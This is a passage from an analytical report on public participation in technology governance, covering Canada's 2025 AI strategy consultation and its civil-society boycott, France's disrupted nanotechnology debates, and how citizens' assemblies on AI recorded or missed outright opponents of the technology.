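An open first round is the best tested of the available methods. The Recursive Public project showed that it can work with a few hundred people and very little money. However, it requires a second round, and someone has to turn hundreds of statements into something people can decide on. The organiser also regains control when it picks the narrow question, unless it lets participants choose from a shortlist or at least explains its choice. Publishing the divisive statements too would show which subjects most need a second round.

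A button marked "this is the wrong question" would be a simple way to let participants reject a question. Neither Collective Constitutional AI nor the Recursive Public project had one, so neither has results on its use. The closest equivalents are Make.org's "Nonsense!" label and OpenAI's "unacceptable" mark, but neither applies to the organiser's question. On its own, the button would be as ambiguous as "pass", so it should open a short menu where participants can say whether they object to the wording, the options, the scope or the organiser's right to ask.

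Some people would reject a question to avoid a hard choice, and a small sample would give only a rough estimate of how common the objection is. If 8 people in a random sample of 100 reject a question, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. An organiser that promises to reconsider any question rejected by 10% of participants would therefore need a much larger sample. It could also test complaints about wording by giving half the participants the original statement and the other half a version the objectors wrote. If the results match, the wording probably didn't matter much. This makes the results less precise, because each version gets only half the votes, and it doesn't address objections to the scope or the organiser.

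A log of removed statements lets outsiders check whether moderators have deleted objections to the question. The Recursive Public team recorded every moderation decision, but their report doesn't include the number of statements removed or the reasons. Their criteria for removal covered statements that were harmful, unrelated or likely to derail the conversation. To an organiser, someone who rejects the whole question is trying to derail the conversation, so readers would most want to inspect that category. A useful log would list each removed statement with the reason, and give the total for each reason. Moderators would have to withhold some text to protect privacy or avoid spreading abuse, and somebody would have to handle appeals.

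The strongest option is to let participants change the remit. Parliament gave Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, eight topics and permission to recommend other constitutional amendments. Its members added reform of the lower house, and economic, social and cultural rights. In the vote, 85% supported strengthening those rights, but no referendum on the subject followed in the next ten years. In 2019, the German-speaking community of Belgium went further by creating a permanent council of randomly selected citizens that chooses the topics for its citizens' assemblies.

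Participants can also take up new questions after a process ends, if somebody helps them. Laurent describes a 2005 panel on nanotechnology in Madison, Wisconsin. The researchers who ran it told members from the start that it should have political consequences. Afterwards, some members formed their own group, sent comments to a federal agency and joined a petition asking the government to regulate nanosilver as a pesticide. The researchers continued to support them.

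Letting groups amend their remit leaves less time for the original question, and groups that change it in different ways become harder to compare. The organiser may also be unable to act on what they add. For example, a team that trains chatbots can't decide a country's energy policy. The organiser could reserve one session in four for questions that members choose by vote, and agree beforehand which outside body will reply to those it can't answer. If members vote to discuss whether the organiser should be running the process, someone else should chair that session.

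## Boycott, disruption and rival consultations

Dev can object to a question and still take part in the consultation. Other people refuse to take part, and a few try to stop the consultation. Neither group leaves anything in the organiser's data, so anyone looking for their reasons has to read open letters, pamphlets and the press. In 2025, Canadian civil society groups boycotted a government consultation on AI. In 2009 and 2010, French activists broke up public meetings on nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of millionths of a millimetre.

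### Canada's "national sprint"

On 1 October 2025, Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. A task force of experts advised the government separately. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) lists the 26 consultation questions. Seven were about commercialising AI and helping Canadian AI companies grow, including "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Three were about safety and public trust, and none was about whether Canada should adopt AI.

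In October, critics sent the ministers an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025). By 6 November it had signatures from 41 organisations, including Amnesty International's two Canadian sections, and 123 individuals, mostly academics. The signatories wanted the government to keep the consultation open until 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey. In the meantime they refused to "participate in and validate" what looked to them like an attempt to claim public legitimacy for a decision already made in private.

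They complained that groups with few staff could not write an informed response on such a large subject in 30 days. They also objected that the task force had no human rights or civil liberties representatives, although the letter described many harms to people's rights, from biased welfare algorithms to sexual deepfakes. They thought the survey used leading language and put business first. Some had already taken part in a consultation on a failed AI bill. They considered that consultation just as flawed and did not want to take part in another like it.

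The letter mostly rejects the framing. It says that AI may be useful in specific cases, but that the real question is whether using it justifies the harm to people, the environment and democracy. Some signatories may have opposed AI outright, since the letter says they did not agree on everything. But the government could have met all three of their demands without giving up its strategy.

The government met very few of these demands. According to the law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, it did not extend the deadline for the public. It added a Black law student to the task force, but only after Black academics complained in a separate letter that it had no Black members.

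The hurry looks unnecessary in hindsight. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the government published its summary of the responses on 2 February 2026, the date the letter had proposed as the new deadline. The strategy did not appear until 4 June. The government had planned to publish it by the end of 2025, so it may not have known that it had time to spare, but it could have reopened the consultation once publication was delayed.

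### How the government read the answers

More than 11,300 people and organisations took part in what ISED called the largest public consultation in its history. They gave about 64,600 answers, so the average participant answered fewer than six of the 26 questions. ISED does not say why people skipped so many. Some probably answered only the questions they knew something about, but others may have objected to the rest. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population but accounted for only 7.6% of the 3,132 participants who gave a location.

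ISED used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers into themes, and people checked the results. It reports that the system categorised at least 90% of responses successfully, which means there could be up to 6,460 errors. These would do little harm if spread evenly, but a model is more likely to misfile an unusual answer, such as one that rejects the question, than one that fits an expected theme. Outside experts suggested using the task force's reports to help find minority opinions, but this would have worked better if the task force had included more of those minorities.

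The summary describes what "respondents" wanted without saying how many wanted it, so the technology news site BetaKit counted keywords in the published responses. Its article *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. The measure is crude, because a response saying that economic growth was not worth the risk would count towards both figures. But it suggests that many critics did take part. The minister's office did not tell BetaKit how it had weighted the responses.

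Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the official summary of the task force's 32 reports with summaries he made using ChatGPT and Perplexity. The experts disagreed about regulation. Some wanted the government to move quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. The official summary largely omitted these disagreements. Geist relied on AI summaries too, but readers can check his claims against the full reports, which the government published. Scassa credits the government for publishing the reports and the public's raw responses, but notes that the official summary does not mention the controversy over the consultation.

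### The People's Consultation on AI

The boycotters launched their own process on 21 January 2026. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), a press release from a Canadian civil liberties coalition, invited people to say "whether–and how" Canada should adopt and govern AI. Anyone could send in anything from notes of a neighbourhood discussion to an expert analysis, and the organisers provided guides for people who wanted to hold their own discussions.

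The organisers closed the consultation on 23 March and sent the results to the prime minister and other ministers a week later. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) describes the submissions, several of which warned about job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory human rights assessments for AI in the public sector, and another group suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI. A parents' group in Vancouver complained that belief in AI's "inevitability" was driving the public dialogue.

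In their covering e-mail, forwarded in *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI* (Marita, 2026), the organisers explain that these views were missing from the government's process partly because of the protest and partly because people lacked the capacity to respond in time. Lack of capacity seems to have remained a problem, even though the rival process gave people about two months. By then the open letter had 275 signatories, over four times the number of submissions. But some submissions represented many people, and 12 came from local group discussions.

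The rival consultation had its own framing. The organisers headlined their press release with the claim that AI needed government regulation, and they planned to use the submissions to build a response to "the threats posed by AI". AI enthusiasts might have felt as unwelcome there as the boycotters did in the government's survey. The organisers asked a broader question than the government had, but mostly of people who already shared their worries.

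Any effect of the boycott on the strategy is hard to find. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, cites more than 11,000 submissions in his introduction to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) and calls the strategy "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". He does not mention the boycott. The strategy promises modern privacy and online safety laws, which many boycotters wanted, but many people who answered the survey wanted them too.

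The strategy also reports that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society and 36% think it is harmful. It treats low trust and poor knowledge of AI as obstacles to adoption, and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. At the launch, Prime Minister Mark Carney said, "The question isn't whether AI will transform our lives. It will" (Baxter, *Quick Quotes*, 2026). The People's Consultation had asked whether Canada should adopt AI, but the government still treated that as settled.

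### France's nanotechnology debate

Public bodies in Grenoble invested €193 million between 2002 and 2005 in Minatec, a nanotechnology research centre, without any public debate before the main decisions. *From Nano Backlash to Public Indifference* (Bensaude-Vincent, 2021) describes how a small local group, Pièces et Main d'Œuvre (PMO), campaigned against the centre and demonstrated at its opening in 2006. The government later promised a national debate. Seven ministries assigned it to the Commission nationale du débat public, a state body that organises debates on major projects, and the commission scheduled 17 public meetings between October 2009 and February 2010.

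Pièces et Main d'Œuvre's *Aujourd'hui le nanomonde* (2009) called for boycott and sabotage under the slogan "Participer, c'est accepter" (to take part is to accept). Jean Bergougnoux, who chaired the debate, had written to the group in July, promising independence from the state, a hearing for every position, and an objective report without recommendations. The group printed his letter and answered it point by point.

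PMO argued that the commission was not independent, because politicians appointed its members, the ecology ministry paid for it, and the ministries that wanted the debate supplied the briefing document. It said that a report without recommendations would commit the government to nothing. It expected the meetings to let angry people vent and go home, and said that if opponents attended, the organisers could claim their approval for the result. PMO also thought that dialogue always ended in small concessions, such as the labelling of genetically modified food. Campaigners had celebrated labelling as a victory, but PMO thought it had only helped the industry to sell the food.

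In a November 2009 statement, *Débat bidon dans un bunker*, PMO explained why it would not attend the Grenoble meeting. It said that the commission had listed 147 possible questions in advance and had excluded subjects such as synthetic biology (the design of new organisms or parts of them). It also quoted the ecology minister, Jean-Louis Borloo, as saying in the film shown at the meetings that the question was not whether to be for or against nanotechnology.

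After one or two peaceful meetings, activists disrupted the others with noise and theatrical gestures. Bensaude-Vincent counts cancellations in five cities, while Pièces et Main d'Œuvre (2010) claimed that half of the 17 meetings were cancelled. The organisers moved the last exchanges online, which may explain the difference, since observers could count such a meeting as either cancelled or held. Le Quotidien du Médecin (2010), a medical newspaper, reports that 3,216 people attended, though the organisers had hoped for 10,000 to 15,000.

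The commission nevertheless insisted that the debate had taken place ("le débat a eu lieu"). Its president, Philippe Deslandes, argued that it had collected a wide range of opinions and made a specialist subject public. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, he cited 1,175 media items, about half of which dealt with the substance of the debate. People at the meetings had been shocked to learn that more than 1,000 products with manufactured nanoparticles were already on sale, and that research on their toxicity received only 3% of the money for nanotechnology programmes. They asked for labelling and more safety research, and some wanted a moratorium. But Deslandes admitted that the state had weakened its case by funding a large nanotechnology programme just before the debate.

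The debate produced little. France began requiring companies to declare nanoparticle substances in 2013, but a law of August 2009 had provided for this before the first meeting. According to Bensaude-Vincent, the government took two years to announce its response, which was to create two websites, one for dialogue and one for information, and then set up neither.

In 2013, French authorities planned nine public dialogues on synthetic biology. Activists disrupted the first one on 25 April, and the organisers cancelled the rest. Bensaude-Vincent thinks the incident gave them an excuse to cancel, because the government already feared the public would obstruct the field. She concludes that France has never publicly discussed the values built into this research.

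### "To take part is to accept"

PMO's slogan shortens an argument that also appears, more politely, in the Canadian letter:

1. The government has already made the decision, so nothing participants say will change it.
2. Taking part makes the decision look legitimate.
3. Critics should not lend legitimacy to a decision that they oppose and cannot change.
4. Critics should therefore stay out.

*Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001), by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, is the best-known treatment of this kind of argument. Young imagined an exchange between a deliberative democrat, who wants citizens to settle political questions by reasoning together, and an activist, who would rather protest outside. The activist makes four objections, and the critics in Canada and France had grounds for each.

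| Objection | Canada | France |
|---|---|---|
| The process shuts out people it affects | No human rights groups on the task force | Ministries supplied the briefing document |
| Even an open process favours people with time and money | 30 days to respond | E-mails to researchers but no posters for residents, according to PMO |
| Earlier decisions limit the options | No question on whether to adopt AI | New research funding just before the debate |
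| Shared assumptions hide the problem | Carney's "isn't whether" | Borloo's "not for or against" |

A deliberative democrat can accept the first two objections and ask for a fairer process, with a better task force and a longer deadline. The other two are harder to answer, because even a perfectly fair discussion of the wrong options would leave out the activist's concern.

When a government consults the public, it has often already decided some things but not others. In 2009, France had clearly committed itself to nanotechnology, but not to a level of spending on toxicity research. In 2025, Canada had committed itself to adopting AI, but its earlier AI bill had died in Parliament and nothing had replaced it. Whether a critic is right to call the decision closed therefore depends on what the critic wants. Edith, who doesn't want the technology, would have had almost no chance of success in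 either country, while someone who wanted stronger privacy rules would have had a better chance.

An open decision doesn't guarantee influence either. PMO cites a 2005 debate on nuclear waste. According to the campaign group Sortir du nucléaire, participants clearly rejected burying the waste and the state chose burial anyway. Organisers could settle much of this argument if, before consulting anyone, they published a list of what they have decided, what remains open and who will decide it.

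**Does taking part make the decision legitimate?** Someone who speaks against a plan at a public meeting hasn't agreed to it, so the slogan is implausible if taken literally to mean that participants consent to the outcome. Herbert Spencer mocked similar reasoning about elections in *Social Statics* (1851), observing that if voting for the winner, voting against him and staying at home all count as consent, people consent whatever they do. His point also applies to boycotters who hope that absence will make their refusal clear, because an organiser can treat silence as agreement too.

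PMO worried, more practically, that organisers would use opponents' presence whatever the opponents had said. The Canadian case supports this, because Solomon counted every submission among the 11,000 behind his strategy, including those from people who had warned against AI. But the boycott hardly reduced that number, since all 275 signatories together would have added only about 2%.

The organisations' names mattered more than their number, because a minister would gain far more from being able to say that Amnesty International took part than from one more anonymous response. An unknown citizen who quietly ignores a survey withholds almost nothing, but such organisations can withhold something valuable if the public hears about their refusal. The open letter and the rival consultation both helped to publicise it.

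The usual argument against a boycott is that it leaves the result to supporters, which matters even if the decision is closed and participation helps to legitimise it. In the invented abortion vote, 60 people agreed and 25 disagreed, and 13 of those 25 either rejected the framing or opposed the technology. If those 13 had stayed at home, the vote would have been 60 to 12, and the organiser could have reported that 83% of those who took a side agreed. Without a boycott, the organiser had to discard the 13 objectors' answers to get that figure.

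PMO would answer that critics who take part may achieve no more than those who boycott. Louis, the member of the earlier French nanotechnology panel who questioned the whole research programme, stayed to the end, but none of that criticism made it into the recommendations. But VivAgora, a civil society group that Bensaude-Vincent later led, held six debates in Grenoble in 2006 that went fairly peacefully despite PMO's attacks. One of the four main concerns they raised was "nanotechnology for what and for whom?", which is close to the question that PMO accused public debates of burying. Opponents of a technology have also taken part in citizens' juries, with mixed results.

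Young did not side with either of her characters. She thought that people who want to correct an injustice need both to argue with others and to protest, that they usually can't do both at once, and that democratic theory should maintain the tension between the two. This is sensible, but it gives little guidance to a group that must soon decide whether to fill in a survey.

In *Deliberation before the Revolution* (2005), Archon Fung argues that people who value public reasoning may turn to pressure and protest, but they should first assume that the other side will listen, try persuasion until it has clearly failed, and then go no further than the other side's refusal to reason justifies. The Canadian signatories do well by this standard. Some had already tried an official consultation, and the signatories told the government what would bring them back and left everyone else free to respond.

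PMO does worse because it opposed nanotechnology outright. It wrote that it refused to play along because it refused the "nanomonde", the world that nanotechnology would create. Its complaints about the process may all have been correct, but a longer deadline or a better commission would not have changed its mind, and a fair debate that ended in support for nanotechnology would not have satisfied it.

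Robert Talisse, another critic of Young's activist, objected in *Deliberativist Responses to Activist Challenges* (2005) that activists cannot simply assume their cause is just, since their opponents assume the same about their own. People who never have to answer the other side's reasons are less likely to discover their own mistakes. This is a good argument against refusing all discussion, but it has much less force against refusing one badly designed survey in which nobody answers anyone's reasons.

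### When protest stops other people speaking

Unlike a boycott, shouting down a meeting stops other people from speaking. In the Assemblée nationale, the French government blamed a few hotheads for the failed nanotechnology meetings and called the disruption "un véritable déni de démocratie" (a real denial of democracy). Some of the people who lost their chance to speak in Lille and Grenoble would have criticised nanotechnology themselves.

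In its defence, PMO argued that opponents had started the only real public debates on the subject since 2003, and that the official debate existed to bury them. VivAgora's meetings show that the opponents' debates were not the only ones. But Bensaude-Vincent agrees that the government decided on a national debate hastily, after the incidents at Minatec, so protest probably helped put the subject on the agenda. The disturbances also brought the subject far more press coverage than 17 quiet meetings would have.

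That argument supports interrupting a meeting, but not shutting it down. Activists who interrupt for five minutes to read out a statement add a view that the organisers left out, and the audience can still respond. If they keep going until everyone has to leave, a small group has decided for everyone else that the discussion isn't worth having. PMO wrote that it would persist even if it stood alone against everyone, which may be admirable in a dissenter but is a poor reason to let one group end a discussion for everyone else.

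Disruption can also suit the government. When the organisers cancelled the synthetic biology dialogues in 2013, research continued and officials no longer had to face the public. The activists stopped what they considered a sham, but they also removed one of the few chances other people had to ask why France was funding this research.

### Refusing the questions but sending an answer

OpenMedia (2025), a Canadian digital rights group that signed the open letter, told the minister that it was boycotting the "biased questions". It instead sent him the results of its own survey, which asked something the government hadn't. Of the 3,020 respondents, almost 60% were more worried about AI than excited, and only 10% supported the minister's priority of encouraging Canadians to adopt it. The respondents follow a digital rights group, so the figures don't represent the whole country.

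This approach keeps the critic's reasons on record without adding to the number of completed surveys, but it still depends on how the organiser reports those reasons. ISED received nearly 300 submissions that did not directly answer its questions. Its report summarises those from businesses, public bodies and non-governmental organisations, but not those from academics and private individuals. It groups the non-governmental organisations' views under much the same headings as the questionnaire, and does not mention that any of these organisations objected to the process. ISED could have corrected this by adding a paragraph next to the figure of 11,300 that named the organisations that refused to take part, gave their reasons and linked to what they had published instead.

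## Opposing the technology: objectors in citizens' assemblies and juries

Between 2023 and 2025, citizens' assemblies in Australia, the UK, Belgium, Ireland and Switzerland all accepted AI on conditions. The published accounts contain almost no record of anyone who wanted to do without it, even though assemblies and juries should be good at recording outright opposition. An opponent of AI who joins one instead of boycotting it can argue the case for days in front of people who have to answer it.

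### What opponents oppose

Some people oppose all AI, like those who voted for an outright ban in Make.org's French consultation. Others oppose a class of systems. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a petition from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, but its signatories may accept software that reads X-rays. Edith opposes a single use, chatbots that discuss abortion, and might accept the same chatbot for other uses, such as planning a holiday.

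Opposition can also be temporary. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. People who say "no, until it is safe" may have the same conditions in mind as people who say "yes, provided it is safe", but the two groups disagree about what should happen in the meantime.

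Assemblies often combine conditions that must be met before a technology is used with recommendations that may not have to come first. The Australian jury on AI in health care recommended that regulators approve only systems that perform at least as well as current practice, and that staff complete their training before using a system on patients. Both conditions would block use until they are met. The jury also wanted a fully funded programme of public education, but did not say whether hospitals should wait for it.

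### "If it is built anyway"

Many opponents have views about the rules for a technology they don't want. Edith might say, "Chatbots shouldn't discuss abortion, but if they do, they should keep their opinions to themselves." In this conditional input, she ranks a chatbot that stays off the subject first, one that sets out the arguments second, and one that gives its view third. The second half of her sentence compares only the last two.

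James Forrester described a similar case in *Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan* (1984). A person can consistently believe that Smith ought not to murder Jones, and that if Smith does murder him, he ought to do it gently. But if Smith is going to murder Jones, a simple logic of duties implies that he ought to do it gently and, because a gentle murder is still a murder, that he ought to murder Jones. An organiser makes the same mistake if they hear "if you build it, audit it", decide to build it, and list the speaker as a supporter of an audited system.

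Suppose a hospital consults 100 people about an AI system for choosing which patients to treat first. 55 people want no such system but would want audits if the hospital bought one, 30 want an audited system, and 15 want one without audits. If the hospital asks only about audits, it can correctly report that 85% want them, but not that 85% support an audited system, because 55 of them would rather have no system.

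The organiser can avoid this by asking everyone two questions: whether anybody should use the system, and what rules should apply if somebody does. It should then report the answers about rules separately for supporters and opponents. An opponent who fears that the organiser will quote only the answer about rules has good reason to withhold it, so it would help to promise beforehand to publish both answers together.

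### Whether members could say no

The table compares the five bodies. The Belgian body's members all lived in Belgium, though it is often called an EU panel because Belgium held it while presiding over the Council of the EU.

| Body | Subject | Could members answer "don't use it"? | Support a proposal needed | Reported objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel, 2023, 11 members | A verdict on AI | Yes, in principle | Not stated | None |
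| Australian jury, 2023, 30 members | When, if ever, to use AI to diagnose disease | Yes | 24 jurors | Three jurors, on two of 15 recommendations |
| Belgian panel, 2024, 60 members | How AI should develop in Europe | Hardly | Not stated | A few, with reasons |
| Irish jury, 2024, 24 members | Whether to increase the use of AI in health care | They could reject an increase | 80% | No counts given |
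| Swiss assembly, 2025, 40 members | AI in general, with issues chosen by members | Nobody put it to them directly | Not stated | None |

In *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024), the Australian organisers invited a refusal most clearly by including the words "if any" in their question. They also balanced the evidence, with one expert video on the benefits of AI in health care and another on its risks. But they slightly favoured acceptance by telling jurors, in the introduction to the question, that people already use AI widely in everyday life (Carter, Aquino and Carolan, 2024, *Supplementary methods and results*). The jury was "not prohibitionist" and asked for a national charter, an independent body to manage it, and a right of access to AI for all Australians.

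Carter and colleagues also describe two earlier British bodies that were asked similarly open questions. In 2018, a jury of 29 people considered under what conditions, "if any", organisations should use automated decision systems. In 2020, a council of 50 people spent 60 hours considering what is and isn't acceptable in biometric technology, such as face recognition. Both answered with conditions, including independent oversight. The council's conditions also included a way for people to decline.

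*How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) reports that members could raise whatever they thought important. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) explains in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* that the organisers opened with demonstrations of 15 AI applications rather than a lecture, which would have imposed a framework. But demonstrations impose a framework too, because they show people what a technology can do for them before anyone has asked whether they want it.

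Petit and Oleart (2026), two researchers who attended all three weekends, disagree with the organisers. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that the panel's task assumed AI would develop regardless of what anyone thought, which left no room to contest that development. The organisers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the US and China, and most of the experts in the opening session were positive about AI. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel helped build support for policies big technology companies had already shaped.

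They are convincing about the framing but less so about the result. The members called monopolies in AI unsustainable, wanted the EU to treat deepfakes as high-risk, and suggested exploring a universal basic income. Big technology companies have not lobbied for most of this. On whether to have AI at all, though, the members' introduction quotes one member's poem, in which "a world without AI is gone".

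The Swiss members chose their own issues. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they rejected an "all-AI" world, asked that everyone remain free not to use AI, and wanted limits on what AI systems may decide by themselves. The freedom not to use AI, like a personal chatbot setting, would do little to help Edith.

The organiser was an AI research centre at a technical university in Lausanne, and its co-director gave the main introduction to AI. One proposal is for lasting public funding for AI research, with the university listed among the possible recipients. This may well reflect the members' own views, since they rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but an AI research centre should still have someone else give the main introduction.

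The UK People's Panel followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit. According to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the organisers began by discussing the AI already in members' lives, such as smart speakers and job application portals. This helps people who know little about the subject, but it also makes it seem too late to refuse the technology. The panel made seven recommendations, including a global governing body and a safe transition for workers. The closest it came to opposition is in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023), which lists "that not everyone thinks this is a good idea" among the things members were glad to hear at the summit events.

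### What the votes recorded

In the Australian jury, 13 of the 15 recommendations were unanimous. The three jurors who had reservations about the other two recommendations did not object to the use of AI. Two worried about extending a right of access to AI beyond citizens and residents, and the third objected to making diverse training data compulsory because specialised data might serve some minorities better.

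Before each vote, the organisers of the Belgian panel asked members whether they agreed to put a message in the report, which a person can accept without agreeing with the message. One objector thought that making polluters pay would punish research, and another asked why the panel should single out AI's energy use when other programmes went unpunished. Both wanted the panel to be less strict about AI. A third member agreed with the content on human oversight but abstained because he had hardly been able to join the debate, so a simple count would have made him look undecided.

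Jurors in Ireland could vote to love, like, live with, lament or loathe each recommendation (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*). A recommendation passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three options. With all 24 jurors voting, 20 had to find it at least tolerable, and up to four could loathe it. This is a sensible way to identify proposals that few people find unacceptable. But a recommendation that everyone loves and one that 20 people can just about live with both pass. Saintraint does not report the votes that would distinguish them.

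The jury made 25 recommendations, including a statutory regulator with the power to impose penalties. In its open letter, quoted in The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, the jury called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland". In The Echo's *AI offers enormous potential benefits in healthcare, leading Cork doctor says*, a member of the oversight panel said jurors were broadly in favour of AI but wanted many controls. Some jurors may still have been against it.

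A minority report would answer that question, but the accounts of these five bodies contain none. The Belgian list of objections comes closest, but the organisers wrote it, not the members. Objectors should write their own statement and say how many people support it. It should appear next to the result they reject, without having to win a vote first.

A citizens' jury in South Australia offers a better model from another field. In 2016 the state government asked about 350 jurors under what circumstances, "if any", the state could store nuclear waste from other countries. Two-thirds said under no circumstances, and one-third would have pursued the plan under certain conditions. The jury's report gave both positions and the share of jurors who held each. The government dropped the plan the following year.

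### Who accepts the invitation

An assembly can record opponents only if they come. Most people who receive an invitation decline or ignore it.

| Body | Invited | Volunteered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 4,123 people | about 490 | 11.9% |
| Belgium | 16,200 people | 1,170 | 7.2% |
| Switzerland | 7,000 people | 177 | 2.5% |
| Australia | 6,000 households | 109 | 1.8% |
| Ireland | Open call | over 500 | – |

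The British rate is less impressive than it looks. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, explains that the invitations went to an opt-in list of potential participants, so people who never volunteer were already excluded. The organisers balanced the panel by previous experience of AI, which is different from attitude, since someone may know a great deal about AI and detest it.

Ireland drew its citizens' jury at random from people who applied, and any adult living there could do so, RTÉ reported. The Irish Examiner's *Public urged to apply for Citizen's Jury to make AI recommendations* addressed people "with an interest in AI and healthcare", next to a photograph of a patient advocate whose cancer treatment AI had helped to plan. The random draw could correct for age or region, but not for who had felt invited by such coverage.

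None of the five organisers published a comparison of how volunteers and refusers felt about AI. The Swiss organisers could have, because they used one questionnaire to ask people both what they thought of AI and whether they would join the assembly. Of the 734 who answered, 37% felt positive about AI and its impact on society, 30% neutral and 31% negative. Compared with all respondents, the volunteers were more likely to have a university education (49% against 44%) and less likely to place themselves well to the political right (7% against 11%). The EPFL AI Center did not report how many volunteers felt negative about AI, which would be the best available evidence on whether opponents stay away.

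Even this would miss the 6,266 people who never returned the questionnaire. The centre thinks the technical subject put some of them off, which would leave the people who know least about AI underrepresented, whatever their opinion of it.

Before deliberating, members of Belgium's panel rated their agreement that AI has many useful applications at an average of 4.9 out of 5. If all 60 answered, at most three can have disagreed, so almost nobody on the panel considered AI useless. But their average trust in AI was only 2.6, and people can oppose a technology they consider useful, so the panel was hardly enthusiastic about AI.

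Small panels may by chance contain no opponents. Suppose one person in ten opposes AI outright. The table shows how often a random panel would include none of them, first if opponents volunteer as often as everyone else, and then if they volunteer half as often.

| Panel size | No opponents, equal volunteering | No opponents, half as likely to volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28% | 52% |
| 30 | 4% | 20% |
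| 40 | 1% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 4% |

An organiser can reduce this risk by considering people's attitudes when selecting members. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, chose its members partly by how concerned they were about climate change, so that the mix matched a national poll. An AI assembly could do the same by asking potential members whether AI should be used at all.

### GM Nation and the opposite problem

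Opponents of a technology sometimes take part in public consultations about it. In 2003 the UK government sponsored GM Nation, a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people returned one. The steering board's report, *GM Nation? The Findings of the Public Debate* (2003), found that 54% of respondents did not want GM crops grown in the UK under any circumstances.

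Independent evaluators then surveyed 1,363 people chosen to represent the public. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues reported in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (2005) that the public shared many of the participants' worries but was less firmly opposed. 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and most of the rest were in between. The questions differed, and opposing GM food is a milder position than never wanting the crops, so the true gap between participants and the public is probably larger than the two figures suggest.

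The organisers had anticipated the problem, so they also recruited 77 members of the public into ten groups, which met twice, two weeks apart, and looked into the subject in between. These recruits became more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical uses and help for poor countries. But their worries about the risks hardened, and overall they moved towards the views of those who had chosen to take part. The steering board concluded that the active participants did not hold entirely different values from everyone else.

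GM Nation shows that a format can attract opponents as well as repel them. Campaigners can ask thousands of supporters to fill in a form, but they cannot arrange for a lottery to select those supporters for a four-day assembly. However, an open process on AI does not have to end in calls for a ban. In May 2026, California opened an online programme to every resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: making AI companies liable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely. Such rules could include banning AI in some places.

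Conditions can also work as a refusal. In March 2004 the British government approved one GM maize with restrictions, and its developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks because the restrictions made it uneconomic. If governments strictly enforced the assemblies' conditions for AI, some products might be withdrawn too, so "conditional acceptance" may misdescribe what some members wanted.

### Polls and petitions for bans

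Polls find far more support for prohibition than the assemblies did, but most of them ask about something else.

| Source | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, US, 2023 | Banning smarter-than-human AI | 63% in favour |
| YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, UK, January 2025 | Outlawing the development of smarter-than-human AI | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, US, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI: never, or not until proven safe and controllable | 64% chose one of these |
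| Make.org, France, 2024 | Banning AI outright | 44% agreed, 38% disagreed |

The first three results concern systems that most respondents had never used, while the Australian and Irish juries discussed software for hospitals. A person could consistently vote to outlaw superintelligence and approve an AI cancer test. The Future of Life Institute's 64% also combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who are waiting for proof that it is safe and might accept it next year. The Make.org result concerns all AI, but its participants selected themselves, as GM Nation's did.

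It would be better to ask a random sample of the public the same question the jury was asked. The Swiss survey came close to this. Although 31% felt negative about AI, 56% expected it to improve health care significantly and only 14% disagreed. People can evidently dislike AI in general and still want it in a hospital, and this alone could explain much of the difference between the polls and the health juries.

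Petitions are harder to compare with a jury because people cannot vote against them and they have no fixed population. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also expressed hope for a flourishing future with AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has gathered more than 100,000 signatures. These numbers show that organised opposition to the most powerful systems exists and that an assembly on those systems would need to hear it, but they do not show how common that opposition is.

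### Changed minds or a closed question

Supporters of citizens' assemblies can argue that members accepted AI because they learned about it. The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and end of the panel, with answers scored out of 5.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

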